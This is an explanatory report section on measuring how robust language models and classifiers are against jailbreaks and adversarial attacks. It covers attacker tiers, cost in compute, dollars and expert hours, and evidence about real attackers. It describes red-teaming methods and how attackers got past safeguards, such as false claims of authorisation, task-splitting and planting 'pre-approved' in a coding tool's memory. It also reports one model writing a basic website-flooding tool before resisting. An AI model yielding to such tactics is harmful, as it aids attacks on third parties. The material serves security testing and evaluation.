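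A white-box attacker can run all three attacks, so the white-box result should be the success rate of the best one. The best attack succeeds on 98% of requests to the original model and 83% of requests to the safety-trained one, so on this measure safety training helps. The gradient attack alone gives the opposite result, because its success rate nearly doubled after safety training. Many reports would print that attack's figures as the white-box result, since it is the only one of the three that uses the model's internals. On Qwen3-4B, the white-box attacker would then succeed on 36% of requests and the black-box attacker on 98%, which violates the nesting rule.

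The gradient result could still help a developer improve the safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the result to that training having used prompts in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack produces strings that nobody would write.

The comparison of 98% with 83% assumes an attacker who picks one method and uses it for every request. An attacker who can see the replies may instead try each method in turn and keep whatever works. If the three attacks succeeded independently, that attacker would break the original model on 99.8% of requests and the safety-trained one on 98.6%, and most of the benefit of safety training would disappear. The real figure for the safety-trained model is probably lower, because requests that resist one attack tend to resist others. The combined attack also takes up to 30 steps instead of ten. Testers should publish the outcome for each request,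 not just the averages, because the combined success rate can't be calculated from the separate ones.

Whether to combine attacks in this way depends on the tier. A no-box attacker with one attempt per request can't tell which attack will work. If two attacks each break a different half of the requests, that tier's result is 50%, while a black-box attacker with enough queries would reach 100%.

Testers also can't choose the strongest attack once and reuse it, because it can change between versions of a model. Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The template attack was strongest against the first version, with 50% success. The iterative attack was strongest against the next, with 75%. Against the final version, the template attack was strongest again, with 90% compared with 79% for the iterative attack. Across the nine models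 on which Ehghaghi and colleagues ran all three attacks, the gradient attack never beat the better of the other two, and it tied only on two models that almost any attack could break.

Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a 2026 report on the security of commercial models, proposes that developers publish success rates for each family of attacks with every release. Readers could then check the nesting rule themselves. They would still need the tier's result, because a real attacker can choose a family that works better than average.

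Ehghaghi and colleagues used no attacks designed around a particular defence, and they expect adaptive attacks would show the models to be less robust. The nesting rule can't correct for that, because if every attack in the collection is weak, the figures for the tiers may be in perfect order and still all be far too low.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots results over a range of attacker budgets, so it shows what happens at twice or half a given budget, which a single success rate doesn't. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) based an early large comparison on such curves in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, running 15 attacks on 16 defended classifiers. One kind of curve plots accuracy against how far the attacker may change the image, and the other plots it against the attacker's effort, counted in steps or queries.

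Their attackers included some with white-box access, some with only a surrogate, and some who could see the target's scores or just its labels. The ranking of defences could change along a curve. The attacks and defences are now out of date, but rankings also change this way with language models. When Ehghaghi and colleagues used the iterative attack, the original Qwen3-4B resisted better at small budgets and the safety-trained version resisted better at larger ones. Which of the two is safer against this attack therefore depends on how persistent the attacker is.

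The nesting rule also applies along a curve. An attacker with 200 queries can stop after 100, so the success rate of the best attack can't fall as the budget grows. If the measured rate falls, the search is probably unstable, and the tester should keep the best attempt so far instead of the latest one.

A curve that flattens is harder to interpret. Ehghaghi and colleagues tuned their gradient attack on a model with half a billion parameters and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B, which they treated as a closed system. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps, then levelled off, reaching 15% after ten. More of this tuning would probably have gained little. But 15% is a poor estimate of what an attacker without the model's parameters could do, given that simple templates had worked on 86% of requests to the smaller Qwen3-4B. A plateau reflects the attack as much as the target,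 so testers should try a different kind of attack before treating it as the tier's result.

The horizontal axis can also measure the attacker's knowledge. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) gave attackers between 1% and 100% of the target's training data. The attackers labeled this data by querying the defended model, trained a surrogate on those labels and used it to create adversarial images. These attackers can be ordered by how much data they have, so the nesting rule applies at each step.

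They tested nine recent defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended model. This result covers only defences from 2020, most of which their developers had tested mainly against white-box attacks. But the method is useful to anyone whose weaker attacker tiers depend on keeping something secret. The photo-sharing site with the gun filter could use it to measure how much protection it would lose if a tenth of its training photos leaked, instead of testing only attackers who have none of the photos or all of them.

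### Uncertainty, and tests with no successes

Each tier's result needs a margin of error. If an attack succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent requests, the usual 95% margin is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A rate of 83% on 200 requests has a sampling margin of about 5 percentage points either way. Ehghaghi and colleagues give a margin of 2 points, based on ten runs over the same 200 requests. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance in the attack, but they don't show how the model would respond to other requests. Even with the wider margin, the drop from 98% to 83% is too large to be explained by sampling.

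The formula fails when no attempt succeeds, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with that outcome, set this chance equal to 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

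If n attempts produce no successes, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate at about 3/n. After 200 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The rule requires independent attempts. Running an attack ten times on each of 200 requests gives 2,000 attempts, but the safe choice for *n* in a claim about requests in general is 200. If the model fails only on a rare kind of request that isn't among the 200, repeating the test will never reveal it. Using 2,000 would put the limit at 0.15% instead of 1.5%. If the judge recognises only 80% of real successes, the limit after 200 attempts with no recorded success rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

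A limit on the success rate applies only to the attacks that the testers ran, not to every attack in the tier. In the SHIELD study, the two weakest attackers never produced the label they wanted on 1,000 pictures. By the rule of three, their attacks have a success rate below about 0.3% on similar pictures. A better attack with the same knowledge could succeed more often. The accurate wording for a report is "the attacks we ran succeed on fewer than 0.3% of such pictures", followed by a list of the attacks.

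### Which tier the public trackers measure

Several organisations publish regularly updated or standardised tests of how well language models resist attack. Their scores differ partly because they test models against different attackers. FAR.AI's leaderboard reports what an attack costs, while three others report how often attacks succeed or how often models refuse.

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark measures robustness against the weakest attacker. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5, which starts with 1,200 harmful prompts and rewrites them using publicly known techniques, such as role-play templates and encodings. The attacker sends each prompt once and doesn't adjust it after a refusal. Goel and colleagues class these techniques as black-box because they need no inside information, but an attacker who can't try anything on the target first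 is no-box. The same is true of version 1.0.

The main score is the "resilience gap", the share of safe answers to the plain prompts minus the share under attack. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists results for 39 anonymous systems. Under attack, 35 of them received a lower grade on a five-grade scale, and none did better than "Good". Even well-known attacks still worked on many systems in October 2025. However, a smaller gap does not always mean a safer system. A system that falls from 60% safe answers to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 90%, but it is much easier to misuse.

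Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index as a combination of four public tests and one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". Those techniques are near the bottom of the black-box range, and the company plans to add more sophisticated attacks. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own computers without any safety filters. Testing open-weight models without filters is realistic, since someone who downloads a model to misuse it can leave them out. But that person also has white-box access and could retrain the model to stop refusing, so common techniques give only a lower limit on what attackers in that tier can achieve. Readers also can't recover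 an attack success rate from the overall index, because it counts answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones.

The strongest attackers of the three are in the public competitions behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, maintained by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break anonymous models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The participants were black-box attackers who could try again after a refusal, but their skill varied widely, and only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke any model. Because the 2.8% averages over all participants, the relevant figure for a tier of skilled attackers is the success rate of the best participants, which is bound to be higher.

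Gray Swan also uses attacks from these competitions in its standing benchmarks. Replaying an attack on a new model without adapting it gives a no-box result. The benchmark scores are success rates for single attempts. In the chemical weapons test, the rate was 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra about half the time, but the real figure is probably lower because some requests are harder than others.

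## Measuring what an attack costs

A success rate for a fixed number of attempts doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes, because fifty attempts on a chatbot might take a script two minutes or an expert a week. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them judged jailbreaks by success rate alone.

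### Four units

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How often the attacker contacts the target, which the provider can see and limit | Work done elsewhere, for example on a surrogate model |
| Computation | The work done by every model involved, independent of the hardware | Human effort, prices and the risk of getting caught |
| Money | Different expenses on one scale, which an attacker can compare with a budget | Wages and tools, which testers usually leave out |
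| Skilled hours | Ingenuity that automated attacks lack | Differences between testers, and how much AI helped them |

A plain count of queries gives them all equal weight, although some are riskier for the attacker than others. Someone trying to get a picture of a gun past a photo site's filter can upload any number of accepted pictures without attracting notice, but each blocked one may bring the account closer to a ban. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) therefore counts only the queries that risk detection. An attack that sends more queries in total can still have a lower count by this measure.

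Research on image classifiers long measured an attack's cost by how far it changed the input. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, added computing time, because an attack that takes days is of little use against a system that works in real time. Their budget for an altered input *x* is

$$B(x) = \ell_p(x) + \theta\,T(x),$$

where ℓₚ(*x*) is the size of the change, *T*(*x*) is the time needed to compute it, and θ is the importance of time to the attacker. Setting θ to 0 gives the traditional measure. They compared 576 attacks, and none was the best at every budget. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody has to choose θ, and the same attack has a different *T* on a faster computer.

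For language models, Xu and colleagues count elapsed time and tokens, including the tokens used by any second model that helps write the prompts. Tokens are easy to count, but a large model takes far more computation to process each one than a small model does.

### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid that problem by counting floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The count doesn't depend on the hardware, and anyone can convert it into energy or money for a particular machine. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations, and working backwards through the model to compute gradients takes about another 4*NL*. The total for one attack step includes the operations used by the target, any model that rewrites prompts, and the judge that scores the answer.

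Suppose an attacker tries *n* harmful requests and may take up to λ steps on each. Let *t*ᵢ be the step at which the attack first succeeds on request *i* (infinite if it never does), and let *c*ₛ be the cost of step *s*. The risk and the average computation are then

$$R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t_i \le \lambda], \qquad C(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{s=1}^{\min(\lambda,\,t_i)} c_s .$$

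A risk-compute curve plots *R* against *C* as λ grows. Suppose an attack uses 10 units of compute per step and is run on four requests, succeeding on the first at step 1, the second at step 2, the third at step 4 and never on the fourth. A limit of two steps gives a risk of 50% at an average of (10 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 17.5 units per request. A limit of four steps gives 75% at 27.5 units.

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve in two numbers. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests:

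$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\,\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}.$$

It is infinite if the attack never gets that far. Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation:

$$AE = \frac{1}{C_{\max}}\int R\;dC .$$

As written, this formula gives the average height of the curve, a number between 0 and 1. Ehghaghi and colleagues report their results as risk per trillion operations, which would require dividing that average by the amount of computation. Anyone who adopts the measure should therefore state how they calculated it.

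Average efficiency is useful when an attack never reaches 50% risk. On the first fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, neither the gradient attack nor the iterative attack reached that level, so both have an infinite compute to 50% risk. The iterative attack was still seven times as efficient, so an attacker with a limited budget would choose it.

The clearest results come from Qwen2.5, a family of open models that its developer released in several sizes:

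| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, 0.5 billion parameters (trillion operations) | Same, 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success within ten steps, small and large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99%, 73% |
| Iterative | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99%, 97% |
| Template | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99%, 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is much better protected against expensive attacks but hardly at all against cheap ones. The relevant cost for a tier is that of the cheapest attack available to it. A white-box attacker can also use templates, so that attacker's cost rises only from 8.2 to 22.8, even though the cost of the more expensive attack rises from 20 to 400.

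These increases reflect model size as well as safeguards. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes far more computation even if the attack needs no more steps. The judge makes the increases smaller, because it has 8 billion parameters whatever the target and accounts for most of the computation in a template attack on the small model. If one counted only the target's computation, each template attempt would take about 15 times as much on the larger model, assuming answers of similar length. A real attacker may run neither model, since a person can read the answer without a judge, and a customer of a hosted service pays the listed price rather than paying per operation.

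An average over all requests can also hide the types of request for which a model is easier to attack. On the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, template attacks needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime.

### Pricing a jailbreak in dollars

Timm and colleagues designed FAR.AI's leaderboard around the monetary cost of an attack. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. From more than 100 million possible combinations, the team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester assembled 500 more from the blocks that tend to work. They left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which can be more effective against strong safeguards but cost much more to run.

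The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each candidate goes through three stages, separately for each model and field:

1. It faces 8 requests and must succeed on at least 4.
2. If it passes, it faces 24 different requests and must succeed on at least 12.
3. If it passes again, it faces all 72. It counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 54, or 75%.

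Running every candidate on every request for four models would have taken 2.16 million trials, whereas the first stage takes 240,000. The first stage discards few good candidates, since one with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
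| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) | 0 | 0 |
| Random candidates per success | 16 | 56 | None found | None found |
| Expert-built candidates per success | 1.3 | 2.2 | None found | None found |
| Spending per success, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

The expert's hit rate was 12 times that of random search on Grok and 26 times on Gemini, but the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five fields, the success rates of random and expert-built candidates correlated at 0.93 to 0.95. Random search may therefore be good enough to rank systems, but it badly overstates what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

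The dollar figures are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each figure by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or $3.65 and $5.00 per candidate. A jailbreak for Gemini cost 4.8 times as much as one for Grok because successes were 3.5 times rarer and each candidate cost 1.4 times as much to test. The difference in testing cost partly reflects the companies' prices and the length of the models' answers, not just their safeguards.

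At the same price per candidate, the expert-built set would cost about $5 per success on Grok and $11 on Gemini. These estimates would be somewhat low, because more of the expert-built candidates reach the expensive third stage. They also exclude the expert's wages, which could easily exceed the cost of using the models.

### The price of the first success

Dividing spending by successes gives an average over a whole batch, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who takes candidates in random order, screens each on 8 requests, tests the survivors more thoroughly and stops at the first that passes:

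$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\cdot\,\big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big]\,\cdot\,\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\,\cdot\, r$$

- *c̄* is the average price of one attempt.
- The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate. *K*₁ is the 8 screening requests, *s̄* is the share of candidates that pass the screen, and *K* is the total number of requests for a candidate that passes.
- *V*/Σ*w*ᵥ is the expected number of candidates before a success. *V* is the number of candidates in the pool, and *w*ᵥ is the estimated chance that candidate *v* passes both tests.
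- *r* is a correction for near-duplicates, which is 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common and larger if they overlap.

Timm and colleagues set *K* to 103. With that many requests, a candidate that works exactly 75% of the time has at most about a 5% chance of passing, and one that works 85% of the time has about an 80% chance.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of candidates pass the screen and 2% pass both tests. Each candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average (8 + 0.1 × 95), and the attacker goes through 50 candidates. With *r* = 2, the cost is $87.50. Without the screen, each candidate would take 103 attempts, bringing the cost to $515. In Timm and colleagues' results, skipping the screen multiplied the cost by about 5 to 11.

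The correction for near-duplicates is hard to justify as part of a measure of attack effort. Ten variants of one trick reveal fewer weaknesses than ten different tricks, but if an attacker draws at random from this pool, the expected number of draws needed to find one that works depends only on how many candidates work. The correction makes more sense as a guess about attackers who would start from a different pool.

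By this method, a universal jailbreak costs from $102 (chemical) to $206 (cyber) for Grok, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's cyber figure at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest field. Of the four fields where testers broke Grok, cyber is the most expensive to attack by the first method but the cheapest by the post's, so anyone quoting such a price needs to state the method behind it.

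**Lower bounds.** No candidate was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three, which implies that if none of *n* candidates has worked, an attacker should expect to try at least *n*/3. They are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but the bound applies to average spending, and an individual attacker could pay less. If the hit rate were exactly 3/*n*, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding within the first *n*/3 candidates.

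The $14,200 floor is the same for all 12 combinations of model and field without a success, including biology for both Grok and Gemini, so it can't rank those systems. It would be ten times higher if ten times as many candidates had been tested without a success. The headline gap of more than a hundredfold compares this floor with the $58 from the simpler method. When both figures come from the appendix's method, the floor is 69 to 139 times Grok's costs and 24 to 46 times Gemini's.

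Timm and colleagues varied the settings one at a time to see how much they affected the cost estimates. With different screen sizes, Grok's median cost across the five fields ranged from $122 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to about $3,300. *K* ranged from 21 to 441 depending on how precise the final test had to be, and the cost changed roughly in proportion. The ranking of the models stayed the same throughout, so it is much better supported than the dollar amounts.

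In one of these checks, the measured cost fell as the bar for universality rose from 60% to 90%, partly because a stricter bar takes fewer requests to confirm. Attackers should not expect a more reliable jailbreak to cost less, so much of the measured cost reflects the confirmation procedure.

An answer counted as a success only if three automated scorers agreed that it was one. In a sample that people also marked, the scorers missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If they also missed a third of the successes of a jailbreak that worked on every biology request, it would score about 67% and fail the 75% bar. That may partly explain why nobody found a biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini, but it can't be the whole reason, because the same scorers passed ten for the older Grok 4.3.

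The price also applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues treat it as a relative measure of difficulty. The launch post warns that it isn't a market price.

### Counting expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute records how long its own testers take to find jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which fits the roughly 40-fold rise the UK government has reported.

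Davies mentions recent work on GPT-5, so the talk dates from around that time. The hours are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Davies attributes the gains to work on safeguards rather than to smarter models, and general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes thousands of hours of attempts to get past the filters that guard the company's models. This total can't be compared with AISI's 7 hours because it counts everyone's time, including that of people who found nothing, whereas AISI's figure is the time its testers took to succeed.

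Leaving out testers who give up makes a system look easier to break than it was for most of the team. Suppose two of five testers break a system after 6 and 10 hours, and the other three stop after 20 hours without success. The average for the two who succeeded is 8 hours, but the median for all five is "more than 20 hours". A report should give that median, along with the testers' experience and any AI assistance they had.

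Measuring attacks in hours and in dollars can lead to different conclusions. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, 7 hours of expert work cost $1,050, far below the $14,200 floor for random search. The two figures come from different models, so they don't show that an expert could break Claude Fable 5 for $1,050. But the floor applies only to random search, and a skilled attacker can use another method.

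### Whether the answers are worth the price

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answer worse because they disguise the request so heavily. If the loss in quality were large, a jailbreak that takes few resources could still not be worth using.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that more capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they used the best of ten ways of asking the question, as a determined attacker would. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to think as long as possible. To get as many correct answers as the model normally gives, an attacker would need to ask Haiku about 50% more questions and Opus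 about 8% more.

The average also understates what the best attackers can do. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its score under one automated attack. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, the same attack got past the company's filters 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance substantially on some tasks. Across all models, they removed 21.8% of the score on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a longer task by itself, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models, used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and included many jailbreaks that current filters would block.

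They conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers unless they have tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. The finding also supports using FAR.AI's prices for the strongest models. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant but didn't check that they were correct, an omission that probably matters less for a capable model.

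### Does a slower attack mean a more robust system?

All of these measures rest on the assumption that a system gets safer as attacks on it require more resources. Athalye and colleagues reject that assumption. They hold that if two defences fail equally often, one is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

Experiments by Athalye and colleagues give good reason to distrust claims that an attack would take too much computation. The developers of a defence that randomly resized images had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to run it, and the defended classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The developers of another defence, PixelDefend, had claimed 46% accuracy under attack, after setting aside a direct attack partly because of the computation it required. An approximation of that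 attack that needed little computation reduced accuracy to 9%. In both cases, the attack seemed to require so much computation because of the methods known at the time, rather than because of the defence itself.

Ehghaghi and colleagues respond by borrowing the work factor from cryptography, where it measures the effort needed to break a cipher. Almost any cipher can be broken by trying every key, so its security depends on whether anyone has the resources to do that. By the same reasoning, a developer can accept an imperfect model if breaking it takes more resources than realistic attackers will spend.

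The comparison with cryptography supports measuring cost, but it doesn't favour a defence that makes attacks only ten times slower. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of keys to try, so a tenfold slowdown is equivalent to adding just over three bits, and modern keys have 128 or more. Cryptographers also quote the work needed for the best attack known after years of public study, whereas jailbreak prices come from a few particular searches, and a better search could suddenly lower them.

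A tenfold increase in the effort an attack requires matters if the total exceeds what the attacker is willing to put in. Going from one second to ten rarely deters anyone, but going from 10 minutes to 7 hours may put off someone acting on impulse. Volume also matters, because a fraudster altering a million images would need about 280 hours of computing at one second each and 2,800 at ten. If the extra effort consists of queries that the provider blocks, each query is another chance to detect the attacker.

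Athalye and colleagues are therefore right that a slower attack is no evidence of a better defence in their setting, where the question is whether an attack exists. A developer deciding about a product can still use the effort an attack takes, if the claim specifies the attackers and their budget. For example, a fourth tester could check the claim about a tier that "three experienced testers found no universal jailbreak in 40 hours each". They couldn't check "ten times harder to break", because it doesn't specify the attack or the starting point.

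### What happens after publication

The cost of finding an attack falls on whoever finds it first. In cryptography, recovering one person's key by trying them all usually doesn't help with anyone else's, so the next attack costs as much as the last. A universal jailbreak is more like a master key, because others can copy it for almost nothing. If finding it costs *D*, *m* people use it and each use costs *u*, the average cost per user is

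$$\frac{D}{m} + u .$$

If 1,000 people share a jailbreak, the cost of finding it comes to $14.20 per person for one that cost $14,200 and about 28 cents for one that cost $278. A high discovery cost therefore stops protecting a system once the finder shares the method, until the provider blocks it.

Providers patch jailbreaks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public ones to work less well. They therefore rewrote most of the published ideas they used, and many of the rewritten versions worked on Grok and Gemini. A patch thus raises the attacker's cost from almost nothing to the cost of adapting the idea, which may be far below the cost of discovering it. FAR.AI's own figure of $58 is a cost of this kind, because it covers recombining and testing ideas that other people had already published.

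The developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so the cost of a published attack stays low for as long as anyone uses those copies.

Publishing an attack also makes it available to no-box attackers, who paste in copied prompts, when previously only skilled black-box attackers might have had it. The no-box tier's success rate can then jump even though the system hasn't changed. A cost figure therefore needs a date and a note on whether the attack is public. Once an attack is public, testers should measure again in two ways, by replaying the published version exactly and by giving someone a fixed number of hours to adapt it. The replay shows whether the provider's patch works, and the adaptation shows how much effort the patch has added for the attacker.

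## Estimating how often each kind of attacker appears

The cost of an attack affects who can afford it but doesn't show how many people will try it. Anyone who wants to combine the tiers into one figure also needs tier weights, the share of attack attempts to expect from each tier. Incident records, providers' logs, attackers' own logs, surveys and expert judgement provide only indirect evidence of these shares.

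### Incident records and providers' logs

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" matched two reports and "adversarial machine learning" matched six. An attack appears in such a database only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and makes it public, so the search shows only that public reports were rare.

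They then examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector refers pages to human analysts when its classification is uncertain. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, of which 9,174 were uncertain. Two of the researchers manually checked these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the pages they discarded simply looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

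The 100 pages used simple tricks, often several at once. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving the name out (16). Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

This is good evidence that simple tricks were common among the pages that confused one detector in one month. It doesn't give a weight for gradient attackers, because a finished page doesn't show how somebody made it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and in the slides for a 2023 talk they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure. The analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently accepted, which is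 the result an optimised attack aims for.

Later papers have tended to repeat the finding without retesting it. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence that real attackers have used gradients to evade systems that detect network intrusions.

A provider's own logs contain far more attempts than any public database, but each log covers only the attackers who reach the system that keeps it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's spam defences. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for suspicious behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content of a post. The first layer stops most attackers who send rapid automated queries, so weights estimated from the fourth layer's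 log would be too low for that tier.

Developers of language models publish some cases from their logs. Google Cloud, for example, has described how the group UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and used it to look for flaws in embedded devices. Such a case proves that somebody uses the method, but to turn cases into weights, a developer would also have to publish how many attempts it detected in total and how it sorted them.

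### Logs that attackers left behind

Attackers who use AI coding tools leave records of their prompts on the computers they work from. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, analysed a collection of these logs in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). The logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers wanted help with writing malicious software, running fraud and finding security flaws.

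Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission. Some said they owned the target, while others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to report flaws. Other attackers split a task into harmless-looking pieces or replaced offensive verbs with neutral ones. One fraudster wrote into the tool's permanent memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so that every later session started from that claim. Talos found no elaborate encodings or other sophisticated tricks.

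Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection, but its case studies are more mixed. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and others repeatedly asked a novice for proof of permission. A model also resisted helping a man build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after writing the basic version.

These logs show attackers' methods more directly than a phishing page does, because they include the attempts themselves, but they are a poor basis for weights. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers exposed the logs by accident, so the collection probably overrepresents careless people. Talos doesn't report how many logs it analysed or how often each method worked, and it acknowledges that some of the people in the logs may have been legitimate security testers.

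The results also apply only to computer security, where attackers can plausibly claim to have permission because professionals do the same work legally. Somebody who wants help with a chemical weapon has no equally ordinary excuse and may need a different method.

The attackers in another case were more persistent. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) analyses data from the servers of attackers who took about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data in a campaign against Mexican government bodies. According to the logs, they attempted jailbreaks and repeatedly reworked their prompts, as a black-box attacker who adapts to refusals would, but we can't estimate how common such attackers are from one campaign.

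### Surveys and expert judgement

Surveys can show how many systems an attacker could reach. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Between April and July 2023, they asked each person whether outsiders could see the training data of one of that person's systems, send it inputs, see its outputs or obtain the model.

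Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack in 4.1% of cases. In 34.6%, they could send inputs but didn't have the model. About 36% of respondents allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed for most of the published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with their results.

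The 4.1% and 34.6% figures describe opportunity rather than attempts, so using them as tier weights would be a mistake. If attackers concentrated on the few models that allow white-box access, most attempts could be white-box. The respondents also reported only the access they knew about, and the survey predates much of the growth in public chatbots and downloadable models. It is more useful for deciding which tiers a report needs.

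A survey could instead ask about attacks directly. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked respondents whether anyone had already circumvented their AI systems. But people can report only the attacks they noticed.

Where data are missing, experts guess how likely each kind of attacker is. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) rated the likelihood of evasion attacks as about zero for white-box attackers, medium for gray-box and low for black-box. They stated that these ratings were their own judgement. They argue that someone with enough access for a white-box attack usually has an easier option. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a classifier could more easily change the patient's record.

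Their own case studies include exceptions. The antivirus company Cylance sold its product to home users, so anyone could take it apart, and researchers who did found text that made malicious files look safe. A weight of about zero may suit a well-guarded internal system, but it would be wrong for a product like this or an open-weight model.

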